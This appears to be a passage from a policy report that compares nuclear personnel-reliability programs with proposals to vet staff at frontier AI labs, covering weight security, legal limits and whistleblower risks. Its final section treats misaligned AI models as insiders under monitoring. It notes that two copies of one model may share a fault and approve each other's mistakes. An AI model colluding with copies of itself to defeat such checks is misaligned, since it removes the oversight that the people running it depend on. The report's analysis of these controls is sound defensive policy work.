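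Before the Air Force took its guards out of PRP, it tried their new reliability standards at six bases and concluded that they covered all nine elements. The Navy and Army kept their guards in PRP because they had no comparable shortage of staff. The Air Force's change may have given guards more reason to hide problems. Guards who cannot meet the standards must now leave their career field and either retrain for another job or leave the service. A guard with a drinking problem therefore has more to lose by admitting it than someone who can move to duties outside PRP.

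Inspections now take place every 24 months instead of every 18. Inspectors ask people how they would handle realistic situations, and Air Force inspectors check records only if the answers reveal a lack of knowledge. The Navy still samples the health records of people it has recently certified or reinstated. Officials at one Air Force wing said the new approach made people more comfortable admitting problems and mistakes. If that is true more widely, it is the most valuable of the reforms, because it addresses the failure that was so damaging at Bangor.

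There is little firm evidence that the reforms worked. Most of the benefits GAO reported in 2017 were based on officials' own accounts, and the Air Force had not yet assessed how effective its new standards for guards were. In 2021, GAO examined 42 of the 2014 recommendations that affected nuclear security forces. The department was using surveys of unit morale and leadership to measure progress on many of them, but the data had entry errors and gaps, and response rates were low. GAO concluded that the department could not tell whether its actions had solved the underlying problems. The department agreed to have its services and agencies reassess how they measured progress.

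## Adapting the programs to frontier AI labs

US advisers debated reliability screening for civilian scientists long before anyone proposed it for AI labs. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute, had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. Ivins died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who handled anthrax for his job. Several government panels asked whether everyone working with such pathogens needed closer vetting.

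### The debate over pathogen laboratories

These scientists already had to pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI searches databases for a fixed list of disqualifiers, including serious criminal charges, illegal drug use, a dishonorable discharge and suspected links to terrorism. By 2009 the government had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6 percent, according to the National Research Council. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won.

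The low rejection rate could mean that the check was too lenient, or that laboratories had turned away unsuitable people before submitting their applications. The council could not tell which, because nobody knew how many applicants were dangerous.

The council judged the FBI's databases adequate and recommended keeping the assessment. It wanted appeals to consider the circumstances behind a disqualifying record as well as factual errors. It found too little evidence that drug testing would significantly reduce the insider threat, but thought a test might be worth considering for people with access to the most dangerous pathogens. In the same year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, decided against a formal national reliability program. It thought the evidence that such a program would stop insiders was too weak to justify the burden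 on research.

False alarms were one reason for this caution, and they are especially harmful in a small field. A laboratory that wrongly rejects a senior specialist may find no replacement, and the specialist may remain in the same research community with a grievance. Intrusive screening could also embitter people who pass, although the council found no clear evidence that it changes their behavior. Another reason was that screening could make employers complacent. An employer that introduces an honesty test might, for example, stop using security cameras and then suffer more theft than before.

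In 2012 the government compromised by issuing rules that require laboratories holding the highest-risk agents, including anthrax, to assess the suitability of staff before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. These rules resemble PRP, but they cover a small group and leave most of the work to the employer.

### What the AI proposals recommend

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers pathogen rules as one model for governing AI systems that companies use internally before release. It suggests that government officials on an oversight board might one day require security clearances and background checks for staff who use the most capable systems.

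Proposals that name PRP or HRP as their model are hard to find. Most writers start from security clearances and add more frequent checks or closer monitoring, so their plans sometimes resemble the nuclear programs without drawing on them.

The most intrusive plan appears in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the founders of Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. It describes what a government-backed project to build superhuman AI would need. Investigators would ask detailed questions about relatives and travel and cross-check the answers. The project would monitor staff communications continuously, and might require people to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris think the ordinary Top Secret process is too slow and ignores useful public and commercial data, so they want new private clearances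 that the government would certify, and an executive order allowing labs to dismiss people who fail.

Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab, but they rely heavily on unnamed interviewees, so the claim is hard to assess. Firmer evidence shows that some threats are real. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit, as well as North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs.

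Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. The group ranked adapted government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important measures. One option is to extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs. Another is to borrow parts of the process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Either way, access would depend on a person's level of vetting, and companies would repeat the checks periodically or when someone's access changed significantly.

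Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out the most detailed scheme. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly defeat the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. In the first draft, from March 2026, a lab assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the requirements increase with the level:

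| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring; periodic criminal-record checks |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their references; notice of travel |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems; restrictions after leaving the company |

The lab rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort. At least two authorized people must always be present there, under the same two-person rule that protects nuclear weapons.

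The drafters accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that labs may need government help to defend themselves against foreign states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise includes personnel security in a proposed national program to reach that level.

### What labs and governments have adopted

Current practice falls well short of these plans. Standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its current security standard, ASL-3, did not cover "sophisticated insiders", because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not commit either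 company to adopting it.

The law requires little more. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but neither sets a minimum standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, and its safeguards include background checks on people who could gain access to the parameters of unreleased models.

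Delaney and colleagues propose that companies confidentially tell regulators how they vet people for high-risk jobs, how many people have each level of access, and how many they have flagged. Regulators could then compare labs, although a low number of flagged staff would be as hard to interpret as the low rejection rate in pathogen research.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum neither requires companies to vet their staff nor sets a standard for certifying them.

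### Which jobs a lab would cover

PRP covers people who can physically reach a weapon or who control its use. The closest equivalent at a lab is the small group who can copy or alter model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The comparison is imperfect because the theft of weights is harder to detect than the theft of a warhead. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the lab may not notice for months.

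Engineering controls can make model weights harder to steal. The SL5 draft would keep weights on isolated systems whose outgoing links are too slow to copy them out quickly. As a hypothetical example, sending one terabyte over a link limited to one megabit per second would take about 93 days. HRP managers must consider such controls before adding a job to the program's open-ended category. A lab that did the same might find that fewer people needed intensive vetting.

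Research ideas are much harder to contain. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. The two-person rule can't prevent a conversation at home. To protect such ideas, a lab would have to vet everyone who understood them, perhaps including most of its researchers. HRP does something similar on a small scale in its transport category, which covers people because they know about weaknesses in the protection of nuclear cargo. Extending that approach to a whole research department would greatly increase the number of false alarms and make each one more damaging.

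### Who would certify staff and executives

A research manager who certified staff at a lab would have the same conflict of interest as a PRP commander, because both need the job filled. A lab would do better to combine a supervisor's report with specialists' reviews, as HRP does, than to leave the decision to the manager alone.

Executives are harder to fit into such a program. PRP requires a more senior official to screen and certify anyone who certifies others, but a chief executive answers only to a board of directors, whose members may owe their seats to that executive. An executive could also do great harm without personal access to the weights, by ordering someone else to copy them or remove a safeguard. A scheme based only on access to computer systems might therefore give the head of a company a low sensitivity level. PRP avoids this mistake by treating command of a nuclear unit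 as a critical position.

An outside body would have to certify the most senior people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes a board for decisions about internal use of AI, made up of independent experts or, for more dangerous systems, government officials. Either kind of board could also vet executives, but a company might disband or overrule a board it had appointed. Government officials would be harder to ignore, but they could use the power to remove executives as leverage in unrelated disputes with the company.

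### Monitoring and removal

The nuclear programs focus heavily on fitness for duty. Fitness checks are probably less useful at an AI lab, where a second engineer can review code before it runs and a tired researcher is unlikely to cause an immediate catastrophe. The AI proposals focus instead on theft, sabotage and foreign influence.

Computer records are a more promising source of evidence in a lab than in a missile field. After its contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret files in 2013, the US National Security Agency expanded its monitoring of staff and began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites these measures in discussing how to protect a national AI project. Labs can also log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. But logs won't show that someone is in debt or under pressure from a foreign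 government. To learn of such problems, a lab would still depend on colleagues and the employee to report them, and peer reporting failed badly at Bangor. Searching employees' personal phones might make them even less willing to confide in the company.

Removal also has different effects at a lab. A sailor who loses PRP certification can no longer reach a nuclear weapon but usually remains in the Navy. A lab could also move someone to less sensitive work, and the SL5 draft provides for suspending access when warning signs appear. Dismissal, which Harris and Harris want to make easier, is riskier because the researcher leaves with the same ideas and now has a grievance. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Trade secret law still applies, but it mainly punishes disclosure after it has happened.

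### Foreign-born researchers

PRP's citizenship rule would exclude much of the workforce at a typical frontier lab. In 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). China is recruiting these researchers, and a policy that drove them away would weaken the labs it was supposed to protect.

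Harris and Harris also regard foreign researchers as essential, and want to expand a program that gives non-citizens limited access to classified work. But they argue that the Chinese government pressures people through relatives and property in China, and that it targets ethnic Chinese people, including US citizens. Even if this is right, it's a poor basis for screening by ancestry, which would flag many loyal people, miss anyone recruited through money or ideology, and probably violate federal laws against discrimination.

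Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defense and semiconductor companies have used for decades. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A control plan sets out who may see which technology and how the company screens and trains those people. Companies look at a person's conduct and connections, such as regular travel to a country of concern or continuing business there. At an AI lab, most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would get a closer review, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest one.

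These plans cannot remove every nationality rule. The government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for military technical data, so labs might have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests. That restriction would be much narrower than barring them from advanced models altogether.

A broad rule can cause serious disruption. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

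### Limits on medical questions, polygraphs and background checks

A private company cannot simply copy HRP's examinations. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers may not ask about a candidate's health before making a job offer. After an offer, they may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has one. After someone starts work, medical questions must be job-related and necessary for the business. Contractors at nuclear sites can require a yearly psychological interview because a federal regulation mandates it. An AI lab would itself have to justify such an interview, or persuade the government to adopt a similar rule.

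The law restricts polygraph tests more strictly. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or request them, with narrow exceptions such as the investigation of a specific theft. The federal government may test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes, so a national project might be able to use polygraphs where an independent lab could not. But because polygraphs have poor accuracy in screening, this is a weak reason to prefer a national project.

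Background checks are easier, but California requires employers who commission certain investigative reports to tell the person being investigated, get their written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because the person investigated could read the findings. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but an employee wrongly suspected of spying would find it very hard to rebut evidence that neither they nor their employer could see.

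### The risk to whistleblowers

Vetting gives managers a new way to remove critics. If an AI lab adopted a rule like PRP's, which allows removal for lost confidence alone, an executive could use it to end the career of a researcher who had warned the authorities about poor security.

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he had written an internal memo criticizing its security. Harris and Harris describe this case and quote another former researcher, who thought labs were cracking down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the stated reason for a dismissal is genuine. The continuous monitoring that Harris and Harris recommend would also help a company discover who had spoken to a regulator.

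A lab could reduce the danger by adopting something like HRP's hearings, with an independent judge and the right to question witnesses. It could also rule that lawful reports to regulators don't count as evidence against a person. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but that protection would be much weaker if a company could present retaliation as a security decision.

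### AI systems as insiders

Some writers would apply personnel security to AI systems as well as to people. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) find that some of the checks made before and after granting trust have no equivalent for AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the idea to models working inside government agencies, with disqualifying behaviors, continuous monitoring and loss of access. Monitoring and removal are fairly easy to apply to models, since an operator can record a model's actions and revoke its permissions. The two-person rule is harder to apply, because two copies of the same model may share a fault and approve each other's mistakes.
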